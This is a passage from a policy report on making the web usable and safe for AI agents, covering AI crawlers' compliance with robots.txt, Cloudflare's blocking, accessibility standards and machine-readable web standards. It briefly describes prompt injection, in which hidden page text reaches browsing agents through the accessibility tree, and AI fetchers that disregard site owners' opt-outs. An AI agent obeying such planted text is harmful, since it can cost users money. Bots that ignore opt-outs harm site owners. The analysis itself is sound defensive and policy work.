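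Some of these scores are misleading. A bot that visits once an hour gets a perfect score on the crawl delay even if it has never opened the file. A bot that already made 30% of its requests to the permitted part of the site scores 0.3 on limited access without changing anything, so its score is hard to interpret without a record of its earlier requests. Under the ban, a bot that checks the file ten times and then takes ten pages scores 0.5, as does one that checks once and takes one page. The best-behaved bots read the file once and stay away, so they leave hardly any requests to measure.

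These problems weaken the finding that bots comply less as the rules get stricter. Bots can satisfy a crawl delay by accident much more easily than a full ban, so some of the fall from 0.618 to 0.261 would appear even if no bot had reacted to the file. But the low score for the ban still shows poor compliance, because a crawler that obeyed it would have requested almost nothing except the file.

Some bots didn't respond to the rules in robots.txt because they never fetched the file. AI search crawlers, for example, rarely checked it. For the site owner, this is no better than a bot reading the file and ignoring it, but it is easier to fix because the bot's operator only has to add the check.

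Impostors are a harder problem, because a bot's name is just text it sends with each request, and anyone can write a scraper that calls itself GPTBot. The scraper's misconduct then counts against OpenAI. Site owners can check some names, because OpenAI publishes the internet addresses its bots use, but checking takes work and not every company publishes a list. Scrapers that pose as ordinary browsers don't declare a bot name, so they weren't among the 130 bots, and they probably comply even less.

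The Duke averages and the results from Liu and colleagues are compatible. The 130 bots included many with no connection to large AI companies, and a big company with a published policy has more to lose if someone catches it ignoring the file.

### How much the count of ignored requests has grown

TollBit has published figures for longer than anyone else, and they appear to show that compliance with robots.txt fell sharply within a year. The first two figures below come from TollBit (2025), the next two from Digiday, and the last from Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*.

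| Period | What TollBit measured | Went to disallowed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Requests from all AI bots | 3.3% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Requests from all AI bots | 13.26% |
| Late 2025 | Requests from all AI bots | 30% |
| Late 2025 | Requests from ChatGPT-User | 42% |
| First half of 2026 | AI page fetchers on European sites | About 15% |

The 30% figure is uncertain, since WIRED reported 13% for the same quarter. The last row covers only Europe and only bots that fetch single pages for users, so it doesn't show that compliance improved in 2026.

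TollBit counts every request to a disallowed page as a bypass, whatever the bot's operator has promised. This is a reasonable measure of what site owners experience, but the figure can rise without any bot behaving worse. Suppose a bot never reads robots.txt and spreads its requests evenly over ten sites. If one site disallows it, its bypass rate is 10%. If two more do, the rate rises to 30%. Many sites were adding such rules during this period. The mix of traffic also changed between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, as training crawls fell by about 15% and fetches of live information rose by about 33%. TollBit also has a commercial interest in the result, since publishers who can't keep bots out have more reason to pay for its services.

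A low count of recorded bypasses can be equally misleading. PPC Land points out that a bot nobody has named in robots.txt can't violate a rule against it, so a new bot with a low count may just be obscure. Blocking also varies by region: only 9% of European sites disallow Anthropic's page fetcher, compared with 26% in North America.

TollBit also found that bots ignored the median European site's rules nearly three times as often as the median North American site's. Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* gives reasons for caution. Only 456 of the 3,906 publishers in the sample were European, and neither Cloudflare nor the security company DataDome saw a matching regional gap in scraping. DataDome found that AI traffic varied enormously between publishers.

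### Pages fetched because a person asked

ChatGPT-User, the bot with the 42% bypass rate, is a user-triggered fetcher, meaning it loads pages in response to a question someone has asked an assistant. It reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that named it in robots.txt. OpenAI doesn't regard this as breaking a rule, and the companies that run user-triggered fetchers disagree about whether robots.txt applies to these bots.

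| Company | Fetcher | Stated position on robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | Its rules "may not apply" |
| Google | Google-Agent and others | Fetchers generally ignore it |
| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | Generally ignores it |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | Obeys it |

The OpenAI and Google positions come from their own documentation, and Search Engine Journal reports the other two. Anthropic also tells site owners they can opt out of its bots by editing robots.txt, and says the bots won't try to get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles sites use to keep out automated visitors. OpenAI applies the file to GPTBot and to OAI-SearchBot, which finds pages for ChatGPT's search results.

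Until December 2025, OpenAI's documentation listed ChatGPT-User among the bots that site owners could manage through robots.txt, and Liu and colleagues had found that the bot complied. OpenAI then removed it from that list, as PPC Land reported. Because the arrangement is voluntary, a company can withdraw from it by editing its own documentation. Owners who had written a rule for ChatGPT-User could no longer rely on it, even though their robots.txt files had not changed.

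The argument for exempting user-triggered fetchers from robots.txt is that they do what a browser does. A traveller could open a comparison site herself, and her browser wouldn't check robots.txt first. Google's list of these fetchers includes Read Aloud, which reads a page aloud to the person who asked for it. Few people would want a rule aimed at crawlers to block it.

A fetcher that loads one page the user named has a good claim to be treated like a browser, but that claim weakens as the agent makes more of the decisions. The traveller might look at four pages before booking, while her agent could open 40 and show her none of the advertisements that pay for them. She might also tell it to check the fare every morning for a month. In some sense she asked for each of those visits, but the site receives a steady stream of automated requests, much as it would from a crawler.

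Robots.txt can't express these differences. An owner can open or close a path to a named bot, but can't allow an agent to read fares while forbidding it to book, or admit it only for a user who is present. Google-Agent can act on a site as well as read it, so the distinction between reading and acting now matters, and some newer permission files are meant to express it.

A company that obeys robots.txt when it fetches pages for users is at a disadvantage to competitors that don't. If Claude declines to open a page because the site's owner disallowed it, and ChatGPT opens it anyway, the user gets a better answer from ChatGPT and may not know why.

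Blocking every crawler can leave site owners worse off, because they lose visitors from ChatGPT but still get much of the automated traffic. A site that disallows OAI-SearchBot disappears from ChatGPT's search answers, apart from plain navigational links. OpenAI may still fetch the site's pages even if it also disallows ChatGPT-User.

### Cloudflare's move from requests to blocking

The alternative is to refuse the request before it reaches the site. TollBit counted a 336% increase, over the year to mid-2025, in sites that blocked or redirected AI bots. Cloudflare can do this on a large scale because it stands in front of more than 20% of web domains. It offered owners a one-click block on AI bots in July 2025, and a year later it divided AI traffic into three classes with separate controls. It announced these default settings for domains that join from September 15, 2026:

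| Class | What the bot does | Default on pages with ads |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Indexes pages to answer questions later | Allowed |
| Agent | Acts for a person, usually in real time | Blocked |
| Training | Collects material to train a model | Blocked |

Lee and Becker reason that an advertisement shows the owner meant for a person to see the page. Owners can change Cloudflare's default settings, but many people never change a default, so a lot of sites will keep the ones Cloudflare chose.

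For the traveller, this could mean her agent can't open the comparison site. That would protect her from the hidden note about the seat deposit, but she would also lose the fare comparison. The rule protects advertising income, and it applies equally to an agent that resists every injection and one that obeys them all. The default wouldn't cover an airline that sells tickets on pages without ads, so her agent could still go there directly.

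Bots that serve more than one purpose are harder to classify. Googlebot collects pages for both search and AI, and Cloudflare said that from the same date it would apply the strictest rule that applies to each bot. A site owner who chooses to block training would also block Googlebot, and could lose the source of most of the site's referrals. Lee and Becker want companies to run a separate crawler for each purpose. Until Google does so, site owners bear most of the risk in that dispute.

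Site owners can refuse Google's AI training without leaving its search results by disallowing the name Google-Extended in robots.txt. No crawler uses that name; the rule only covers what Google may do with pages that Googlebot has already copied. This is why Liu and colleagues found that blocking at the network couldn't stop Google's AI training. Cloudflare can detect a visit but not how the copy is used afterwards, so an owner who wants to stay in Google's search results still has to trust Google to honor the request.

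Blocking also works best against bots that identify themselves. Many scrapers look like human visitors, according to Digiday. TollBit's chief executive, Toshit Panigrahi, told Digiday that most publishers can use only one security provider, while AI companies can switch between dozens of scraping tools. If only the bots that identify themselves get blocked, operators have a reason to disguise theirs. Cloudflare tries to counter this by letting bots earn a "Verified" status that makes them eligible for access. They lose it if Cloudflare catches them violating a site owner's stated preferences. Signed requests, which let a bot prove who runs it, would make such a status harder to fake.

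Site owners who block crawlers themselves can interfere with the voluntary system. Anthropic warns that blocking its bots' IP addresses may not work as a lasting opt-out, because a blocked bot can't read robots.txt. Under RFC 9309, a crawler that gets a "forbidden" error when requesting the file may behave as if the site had no rules. If it later returns from an address the owner hasn't blocked, it may have no record of the owner's opt-out.

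### What sites pay

Cloudflare found that bots made 57.5% of web page requests in June 2026 (Fortune, 2026). That figure covers all automated traffic, including search crawlers and monitoring tools. TollBit counted AI bots alone and found one visit for every 31 human visits in late 2025, up from one for every 200 at the start of that year, according to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*. DataDome has seen a ratio of one to ten at some publishers.

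The load on a server depends on which pages the bots request. A server can send the same saved copy of a news story to thousands of visitors, but it usually has to build a new shopping cart page each time. PPC Land cites data from the hosting company Kinsta in which AI bots requested cart pages 3.75 million times in a day. Liu and colleagues mention reports of crawlers sending small sites so much traffic that it resembled a deliberate attack. These anecdotes don't establish what an average site spends on the extra traffic.

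A site owner can ask bots to slow down by adding a Crawl-delay line, which Anthropic's crawlers accept, but RFC 9309 doesn't include it and other crawlers may ignore it. A one-second delay still allows 86,400 requests a day, while a 30-second delay allows 2,880. Keeping the file up to date also takes time. Thunderbit, which sells a scraping tool, says a comprehensive list of AI bots to block has about 25 names, and Anthropic asks owners to repeat the opt-out on every subdomain.

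Keeping crawlers out may hurt a site more than letting them in. According to PPC Land, researchers at Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School found that news publishers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks of blocking AI crawlers through robots.txt. The drop showed up in data on a panel of human readers, so it wasn't only a loss of bot traffic.

Lost AI referrals would explain little of that loss. A publisher with a million weekly visits would lose 70,000 of them. If AI tools supply 0.12% of referrals, they send it at most 1,200 visits a week, which would explain less than 2% of the loss. Digiday quotes a higher estimate from the marketing company Conductor, which put AI referrals at 1% of all website traffic across ten industries, but that would still account for only 10,000 visits. Perhaps people who see a publisher's name in an AI answer visit the site later without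 clicking a link. Publishers that blocked crawlers may also have been losing readers for other reasons, which is difficult to rule out because the blocks weren't assigned at random. A publisher deciding whether to block should take the 7% seriously but not treat it as a forecast.

### Legal force and the search for a clearer signal

In the European Union, a line in robots.txt can have legal consequences. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive allows text and data mining of lawfully accessible works unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that right in a machine-readable way. Thunderbit reports that European publishers and their lawyers settled on robots.txt as the usual place to reserve it, and it found 275 sites that cite the directive in their files. Companies that sign the copyright chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to using crawlers that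 follow RFC 9309, the robots.txt standard.

American law has given the file less weight. The publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had illegally circumvented a technical protection by ignoring the publisher's robots.txt. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed that claim, comparing the file to a sign that asks visitors to keep off the grass. Ziff Davis could still pursue its claims that OpenAI infringed copyright by copying its articles, and those claims don't depend on whether the file counts as a technical protection.

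Even an operator who wants to comply may not know what a site's owner wants. A line that disallows GPTBot doesn't show whether the owner would also block a crawler they have never heard of, or what they would let anyone do with a page after obtaining it. Several groups have proposed clearer signals, but few sites use them. Liu and colleagues found a "noai" tag on 17 of the 10,000 most popular sites. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a survey by a standards body for the news industry, found that only 4% of the 194 publishers that blocked GPTBot also had the file designed for reserving rights under the EU directive.

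The IETF set up a working group on AI preferences in 2025 to agree on a common vocabulary. Its drafts would let an owner state, in robots.txt or alongside each page, whether others may use the content for purposes such as training AI. The group missed its original target of August 2025, after members struggled to agree on how to define the different uses. Cloudflare has meanwhile gone ahead with a vocabulary of its own, which it adds to the files it manages for customers:

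```
Content-Signal: search=yes,ai-train=no,use=reference
```

This line permits indexing for search but not training. The last part, which Cloudflare began testing in July 2026, is a request that bots only index the page, quote excerpts and link back. By May 2026, an earlier version of the template was in use on 4.5% of the 10,000 top sites whose robots.txt files Thunderbit could read.

An agreed vocabulary would be as voluntary as robots.txt, so it wouldn't stop scrapers that already ignore the file. It could still help in Europe, where a developer would find it harder to argue that a reservation written in a standard format wasn't machine-readable.

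## Accessibility standards and the cost of changing every website

Unlike robots.txt, which leaves the work to whoever runs the crawler, accessibility rules require website owners to build pages that disabled people can use. Campaigners and governments have pressed owners to do this since the 1990s, first with guidelines and then with laws, which makes it the longest trial so far of a scheme that depends on third parties changing their own sites.

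### What the guidelines require

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) come from the World Wide Web Consortium, which publishes many of the web's standards. They sort their requirements into levels A, AA and AAA, and laws usually demand the first two. Many of the requirements are concrete:

- Ordinary text needs a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 against its background. The ratio is (*L*₁ + 0.05) / (*L*₂ + 0.05), where *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the brightness of the lighter and darker colours on a scale from 0 to 1. Black on white scores 21. A light grey with a brightness of 0.32 scores only 2.8 on white, so it fails.
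- An image that conveys information needs a text alternative, so that a screen reader (software that reads a page aloud or sends it to a braille display) has something to read.
- Visitors must be able to operate the page from a keyboard, because many people can't use a mouse.

The guidelines fit the social model of disability, which British activists developed in the 1970s and the sociologist Mike Oliver named in 1983. It distinguishes impairment, such as blindness, from disability, which is the exclusion that badly designed surroundings add. If a blind traveller can't book a flight because the airline's calendar opens only with a mouse, the barrier is the calendar, and the airline should fix it. Critics, some of them disabled scholars, reply that pain and fatigue would still limit people in a perfectly designed world.

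### Eight years of scans

WebAIM (2025), a nonprofit at Utah State University, checks the home pages of the million most popular websites every February. It runs an automated checker on each page after the scripts and styles have loaded, and it counts faults that very probably break WCAG. Ott (2026), in *This, Still Not for Everyone*, gives the share of home pages with at least one such fault:

| 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
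|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97.8% | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.8% | 96.3% | 95.9% | 94.8% | 95.9% |

Between 2019 and 2025, the share of web pages failing accessibility standards fell by half a percentage point a year. At that pace, it would take about 190 years to reach zero.

The 2026 result only returned the share of failing pages to its 2024 level, although Gullo (2026), in *AI Is Breaking the Web Faster Than It's Fixing It*, writes that it wiped out six years of progress. The average number of errors per page followed a similar pattern, falling from 56.8 in 2024 to 51 in 2025 and rising to 56.1 in 2026. Ott thinks a statistician would probably call the latest rise in failing pages normal variation. With a million pages, sampling error is a few hundredths of a percentage point, which is too small to explain the rise. But the list of popular sites changes from year to year, which could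 move the figure.

The scan misses many errors. Software can detect a missing image description, but it can rarely detect a wrong one. The scan also stops at the home page, so it never reaches the airline's payment form. WebAIM therefore warns that a page with no detected errors may still be inaccessible. The results can also make pages look worse than they are, because a single error fails a page, and in 2025 almost a quarter of home pages had five errors or fewer.

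Six kinds of fault account for 96% of the errors. The table lists the five most common, with 2026 figures from Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement*.

| Fault | What it does to a visitor | Home pages, 2025 | Home pages, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-contrast text | People with weak sight can't read it | 79.1% | 83.9% |
| Image with no text alternative | A screen reader skips it or reads out a file name | 55.5% | 53.1% |
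| Form field with no label | A blind visitor doesn't know what to type | 48.2% | 51% |
| Link with no text | Nobody can hear where it leads | 45.4% | 46.3% |
| Button with no text | Nobody can hear what it does | 29.6% | 30.6% |

The sixth is a missing language setting, which can make a screen reader pronounce French as if it were English. Most of these faults can be fixed with one short change to the page's code, yet the same six have been the most common for years. After the 2026 results, WebAIM argued that the faults persist partly because their effect on disabled people is easy for organisations to overlook.

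### Why errors rose in 2026

*Websites got less accessible in 2026 as AI sped up the build* (McSaveney, 2026) quotes WebAIM's two suggested causes of the decline: developers rely more on other people's frameworks and libraries, and on "automated or AI-assisted coding practices". The second cause is hard to check. HTTP Archive, which tracks how people build websites, points out that there is not yet a reliable way to tell whether AI helped create a site.

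Larger pages explain much of the rise in errors. *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (Lancaster and Cutmore, 2026) puts the average home page at 1,437 elements (headings, images, buttons and so on) and describes this as a 22.5% increase in one year. But WebAIM counted 1,257 in 2025, so the one-year increase was 14%, and 22.5% is the increase since 2024. Errors per page rose by 10%, more slowly than the number of elements. A disabled visitor could expect an error on one element in 24 in 2025, and on one in 26 in 2026. WebAIM cautions against reading much into that ratio, because developers can lower it by adding elements that do nothing. Still, developers don't seem to have started making more mistakes per element.

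Most of the increase in errors was on pages without ARIA, although many people also blame ARIA for it. ARIA is a set of attributes that developers add to a page's code so that assistive software can identify a custom-built control and what it does. Its use grew by 27% in a year. From 2025 to 2026, the average number of errors rose from 57 to 59 on pages with ARIA and from 27 to 42 on pages without it. Some of the larger increase could be because better-built pages adopted ARIA and so left the group without it.

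Indirect evidence supports the AI explanation. McSaveney cites a survey of 2,530 digital professionals by Level Access, which sells accessibility testing. Of those using AI, 61% said it had sped up design, 51% development, and only 30% testing. If teams build faster than they check, more faults will get through. *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (2026) also cites research in which language models wrote interface code with accessibility barriers even when researchers asked for accessible code.

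### Rules for public bodies in the United States

The US Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) recounts how long it took to write a web accessibility rule for state and local governments. The department asked for comments in 2010, abandoned the effort in 2017, restarted it in 2023 and published the rule in April 2024. The rule requires these bodies, including public schools and universities, to meet WCAG 2.1 at level AA. Those serving 50,000 people or more had until April 2026, and smaller ones had until April 2027.

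The department estimated that the first year's work would cost $16.9 billion and upkeep about $2 billion in each later year. Over a decade the upkeep comes to $17.9 billion, slightly more than the first year's work, because every new page and document has to comply too. Small governments bear 53% of the total cost. The department expected the benefits to exceed the costs, estimating averages of $4.5 billion and $3.2 billion a year, respectively, with deadlines a year later than the original ones.

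Four days before the first deadline, the department moved both dates back a year, to April 2027 and April 2028. It said it had overestimated the staff and technology available to public bodies, and in particular that generative AI can't yet reliably repair inaccessible content at scale. It added that governments were using AI to produce new content that might also be inaccessible. It also worried about lawsuits, because Congress gave individuals the right to sue public bodies under this part of the Americans with Disabilities Act, and the department couldn't protect governments from those suits by declining to enforce the rule.

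Disability and accessibility organisations had opposed any delay. The National Federation of the Blind argued that the rule was already a compromise after 14 years of consultation, and others said that postponing it would penalise the colleges that had done the work. The department disagreed that it would penalise them, since a college that already complies loses nothing from the delay. It accepted that some disabled people would have to request accessible copies of documents and wait for them.

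The department valued the savings from the delay at $2.8 billion. Part of that comes from paying for the first repair a year later. The rest comes from counting one less year of upkeep in the ten-year period it studied, which also means one less year of accessible websites. The department couldn't quantify what disabled people would lose, so there is no dollar figure for that loss to compare with the $2.8 billion.

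### Rules for businesses

No federal regulation sets a technical standard for American businesses' websites. Businesses do have a general duty not to discriminate, which private plaintiffs enforce. In 2019 a federal appeals court let a blind man sue Domino's Pizza because he couldn't order through its website and app with a screen reader. Plaintiffs now file thousands of such suits a year. Under federal law they can win a court order and legal fees but not damages, though some states also allow damages.

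Private lawsuits can go ahead even when a regulator lacks the time or will to act. But a small shop that receives a legal demand often finds it cheaper to settle than to rebuild its website, so the same faults may still be there for the next plaintiff to find.

Since 28 June 2025, the European Accessibility Act has required businesses to make a range of services accessible, including online shops, consumer banking, e-books and the sale of passenger tickets. An airline that sells flights to people in the EU, for example, has to make its booking pages accessible. Service companies with fewer than ten employees and a turnover of no more than €2 million are exempt, and other companies can claim that a change would be a disproportionate burden. National authorities enforce the law. WebAIM's 2026 scan took place eight months after the Act took effect, but it covered home pages worldwide, so its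 result doesn't show whether the Act is working.

Governments can also influence businesses through what they buy. New Zealand's draft accessibility standard, which McSaveney expects to take effect in early 2027, would make agencies require compliance in every technology contract. A company that supplies a chat tool to one ministry would have to make it accessible, and its other customers would probably get the improved version.

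Some evidence suggests that legal duties help. US federal agencies have had to make their websites accessible since 2001, and in WebAIM's 2025 scan, home pages on .gov domains averaged 19.6 errors, compared with 59.7 for travel sites and 71.2 for shops. But government sites also carry less advertising, and pages with adverts tended to have more errors, so the law may explain only part of the difference.

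### Overlays

A business that wants to avoid both the lawsuit and the rebuilding can buy an overlay. This is a piece of code, often a single line, that loads another company's software into the visitor's browser. The software is meant to correct the page there, without changing the site's own code.

An overlay can darken pale text, but it has to guess at anything that depends on what the site's owner meant. Suppose an airline uses a photograph of a plane as the link to its baggage rules. An AI overlay might describe it as "white aircraft at sunset", which is correct but doesn't tell users where the link goes. Masoodi (2026) likewise argues in *Can AI Fix Web Accessibility?* that AI can help a great deal while people are building a page, but can't fix the page once it is running.

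In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, accused the overlay company accessiBe of falsely claiming that its product could make any website comply with WCAG. The commission also alleged that accessiBe had passed off reviews by people connected to it as independent. The company agreed to pay $1 million, and the commission's final order that April bars it from making compliance claims without evidence. accessiBe's *The web got harder to navigate this year* now recommends building accessibility in rather than patching it afterwards.

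Language models have improved automatic repair, but they still miss many faults. *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* describes a study in which ChatGPT fixed 37 of 39 detected faults on two websites, and a larger study of 88 sites in which only about 70% of faults proved fixable. At that rate, a home page with 56 errors would still have about 17. The paper's researchers also knew of no earlier study that had checked whether such repairs damage pages that already work. This is a serious gap if software is going to make repairs without human review.

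### What a browsing agent reads

To serve screen readers, browsers build a second version of every page called the accessibility tree. It leaves out colours and layout and lists each element with its role, its name and its state, such as whether someone has ticked a box. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) explains that many agents read this tree because it is much shorter than the page's full code. An agent therefore runs into some of the same faults as a blind visitor. Here are two ways to build a button:

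```
Code on the page                                   In the accessibility tree
<button>Book flight</button>                       button, "Book flight"
<div onclick="book()"><img src="go.png"></div>     image, no name
```

The two versions can look identical on the screen, but in the second, neither the screen reader nor the agent can tell that there is anything to press. Faults like this are common enough that developers often give agents screenshots as well.

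OpenAI's *Publishers and developers FAQ* advised website owners to add ARIA roles and labels so that the agent in its Atlas browser could understand their pages. OpenAI has since withdrawn the browser, according to its *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*. The accessibility specialist Roselli (2025) had already argued in *OpenAI, ARIA, and SEO* that the advice would make the web worse. An ARIA label replaces what a screen reader would otherwise announce. If a travel site labels its "Book" button "cheapest Lisbon flights, best deal" to attract agents, a blind customer hears the sales pitch and may not realise that this is the button for booking.

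### Whether accessible pages make agents more reliable

The most detailed experiments are in *Affora* (Gao, 2026), which compared nine ways of building the same sixty page components, such as menus and date pickers. Agents completed 91% of the tasks with plain HTML, the web's basic page language, and between 68% and 87% with each of eight popular libraries of ready-made components. The tasks were the same throughout, so the differences came from how developers had built the components.

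Gao then repaired a set of faulty components in stages. Correcting their roles, names and states, which is ordinary accessibility work, raised the agents' success from 43% to 67%. Success reached 90% only after Gao also kept every option and result permanently in the page's structure. A menu whose options appear after a click can work well with a screen reader, but an agent may plan its next step without knowing the options exist.

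In another comparison, Gao tried several fixes on the same set of tasks:

| What the site's owner adds | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46 of 60 |
| ARIA and structured data | 45 of 60 |
| A separate file of instructions for agents | 60 of 60 |
| Gao's rebuilt components | 60 of 60 |

The ARIA result counts against OpenAI's advice. Extra labels probably don't help much when the control underneath still doesn't work properly. The models were small or mid-sized, so stronger agents might cope better with the faulty versions. Gao also both designed the components and ran the tests, and the results were weaker on software that other people had built. In a copy of an online shop, introducing one fault cut the success rate from 15% to 7%, and repairing it brought the rate back to 16%. This is good evidence that the fault mattered, but the agents failed at most of the tasks either way.

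*Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* (2026) found a bigger effect with three older models on two versions of an online shop. On the version designed for agents, the models passed 89.3% of tasks, compared with 49.3% on the ordinary version, and needed about 30% fewer steps. The redesign combined clearer labels with structured data and other changes, so the effect of accessibility alone is unknown.

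### Whether accessible pages make agents safer

Neither study measured harm, but more reliable agents should make fewer accidental mistakes. For example, correctly labeling the two date fields on a booking form makes an agent less likely to enter the return date as the departure date and buy the wrong ticket.

Accessibility standards don't protect against an attacker. *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (Johnson, Pham and Le, 2025) showed that hostile text on a page can reach an agent through the accessibility tree and take control of it. Accessibility also complicates a safeguard in the flight example, where the comparison site removes text that people can't see. Blind visitors need image descriptions and button labels, which are often invisible to sighted visitors. A site that deleted all its hidden text would break its accessibility, so it has to work out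 which hidden text is legitimate.

### How far the comparison with disability goes

The case for making websites adapt to disabled people rests on rights. A blind traveller is entitled to buy a ticket like anyone else, and she can't change her blindness to suit the website. An AI agent has no such right, and the company that makes it can improve it, so an airline's duty to label its forms for blind customers doesn't extend to companies like OpenAI. The $4.5 billion a year in benefits that the Justice Department expects from its rule would also go mostly to the public, while much of the gain from making websites easier for agents would go to AI companies and their customers.

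Models also improve much faster than websites. The share of home pages with detected accessibility failures fell by three percentage points in six years. Gray Swan's hidden-instruction attacks succeeded about a third as often against GPT-6 Astra as against GPT-5.6 Sol, which was released earlier the same year. Developers would wait a very long time if they relied on site owners to make the web safe for their agents.

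Partial compliance also helps security less than it helps access. If one airline in ten builds an accessible site, a blind traveller can book with that airline. But even if 90% of websites adopted a rule against hidden instructions, a far higher share than comply with WCAG, an agent that opened pages on 40 sites would still visit about four that hadn't. A single successful injection could cost the traveller her £150.

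The comparison is stronger where disabled people use agents themselves. Pope Tech's *The Human Side of the Web with Jared Smith* (2026) reports that in WebAIM's latest survey of screen reader users, 92% use AI in some way to improve their experience online, and 84% think more accessible websites would help them more than better assistive technology would. The first figure includes any use of AI, such as describing a photograph, so the share who rely on agents may be much smaller. The second suggests that most of these users still want websites fixed, even though they have the new tools. Pages that an agent can't use, and sites that block agents, also shut out the people who depend on agents.

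Some of the work for these users falls on the agent's developer. In *A11y-CUA Dataset*, Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues (2026) recorded eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people doing 60 everyday computer tasks, then gave the tasks to agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 78% of them when it could use the screen and mouse normally, 42% when it could use only a keyboard, as many blind people do, and 28% when the screen was magnified. So an agent's success on a website doesn't show that a blind person could use the site.

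Agents that point and click are also harder for blind people to supervise than for sighted people. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues note that blind users get little accessible feedback about what an agent is doing, so they can't easily notice a mistake or take over. OpenAI's advice to watch an agent while it works on a bank's website assumes the user can see the screen. Site owners can't fix this, because the missing information is in the agent's software.

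Agents might still give site owners a commercial reason to improve their pages. *EmbeWebAgent* (2026) found that the labels its agent needed overlapped with those that help screen reader users, so the same work could serve both. But the prospect of more sales hasn't persuaded shops to make their pages accessible to disabled customers, and shops now have a cheaper way to attract agents. In Gao's comparison, a separate file of instructions worked as well as rebuilding the page. A shop that adds only the file may sell more to people with agents without giving its "Buy" button a name that a screen reader can announce.

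## Machine-readable web standards that spread and those that did not

A shop that publishes a file of instructions for agents is repeating an old idea. Since 2001 engineers have asked site owners to describe their pages in formal logic, label their products, declare their privacy practices and encrypt their connections, so that software could use websites more easily or more safely. Most of the web now uses encryption and about half of pages carry labels, but few owners described their pages in formal logic, and many made false declarations about privacy.

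### The Semantic Web and "Metacrap"

In May 2001 Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, described something close to today's agents in a *Scientific American* article written with James Hendler and Ora Lassila. In their example, a woman's software agent finds her mother a physical therapist who accepts her insurance, works within 20 miles of her home and has a good rating, then fits the appointments around the family's diaries. The three wanted site owners to publish facts in a form that software could already process, rather than relying on software to understand ordinary pages. They called the result the Semantic Web.

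A site would write each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. An airline might publish the first of these lines and rely on other people's data for the rest:

```
flight XY123      arrives at       Lisbon Airport
Lisbon Airport    is located in    Portugal
Portugal          is a member of   European Union
```

The terms come from an ontology, a formal dictionary with rules about how its terms relate. With the right rules, software could infer that the flight lands in the EU even if no page includes that fact.

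The airline would need staff who understood the notation. If a competitor used a different term for "arrives at", somebody would have to match the two. The airline would gain nothing until agents existed to read its data, but nobody had much reason to build those agents until many airlines had published some, and no one could make the airlines start. In 2006 Berners-Lee and two co-authors conceded that the idea remained largely unrealised. It has done better in biomedical databases, library catalogues and Wikidata, where people maintain shared data as part of their work or as a hobby.

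In his August 2001 essay "Metacrap", the writer and activist Cory Doctorow had given seven reasons why publishers would never supply reliable metadata (data that describes other data). The best known are that people lie, because a false label can bring in visitors, and that people are lazy. He also argued that sellers make careless mistakes even when the mistakes cost them money, citing nine eBay listings that misspelled the Palm Pilot, a handheld computer, as "Plam". He had more faith in evidence that people leave unintentionally, such as the links between pages that Google counted.

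What he described had already happened to the keywords meta tag, which let site owners list search terms in a hidden part of a page. Many filled it with popular words unrelated to their content. Google confirmed in 2009 that it ignored the tag when ranking pages.

### Schema.org's labels

Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched schema.org in June 2011. It is a shared vocabulary for labelling common things such as products, recipes and events, and it requires no formal reasoning. A shop selling a suitcase might add this to its page, along with a line naming the vocabulary:

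```
{
  "@type": "Product",
  "name": "Cabin suitcase, 40 litres",
  "offers": {
    "@type": "Offer",
    "price": "45.00",
    "priceCurrency": "GBP"
  },
  "aggregateRating": {
    "@type": "AggregateRating",
    "ratingValue": "4.6",
    "reviewCount": "212"
  }
}
```

When a shop labels the prices and ratings on its pages, Google can show them beside the shop's search result. The shop benefits immediately, whether or not any other shop uses the labels. In one of Google's case studies, the film site Rotten Tomatoes had a 25% higher click-through rate on labelled pages than on unlabelled ones. Google chose that example and the pages may have differed in other ways, so a typical site should expect a smaller gain. The work is also small, because shop software and blogging plugins write most of the labels automatically.

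HTTP Archive found JSON-LD, the format in the example, on 41% of pages in 2024, up from 34% in 2022. Web Data Commons, which extracts labels from a public archive of the web, found structured data on about half the pages in its late-2024 release. That count includes older formats and other vocabularies.

Some publishers lied in their labels. Companies added their own favourable ratings, and in 2019 Google stopped showing stars for reviews that a business hosted about itself. False prices are easier to catch, because Google can compare the label with the page that shoppers see. If it finds misleading labels, it can remove a site's enhanced results. Honest sites can lose them too. In 2023 Google stopped showing labelled questions and answers for nearly all sites except well-known government and health ones.

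Doctorow was therefore right that owners would be lazy and that some would lie, but he was too pessimistic about metadata. Plugins produced it for the owners, and search engines checked what they could and ignored some of the rest.

The labels may help agents too. The online shop in *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* exposed its product data through JSON-LD and separate data files, among other changes. Agents' success rate rose from 23% to 100% at extracting product details and from 17% to 93% at comparing products. It rose by only seven points at looking up the shop's policies, which could be chance. Labels probably help agents find facts more than they help them operate page controls, since adding labels didn't help with the menus and date pickers in Gao's tests.

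### False privacy policies in P3P

A customer will probably notice a wrong price on a suitcase, but false statements about privacy are much harder to notice. The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2002, let a site declare its privacy practices in a form that browsers could read. The full policy was a detailed file, but a site could also send a compact policy, a string of short codes, with each cookie (a small record that a site stores in a visitor's browser, often to recognise her later). The visitor would set her preferences once, and her browser would compare every site's codes with them.

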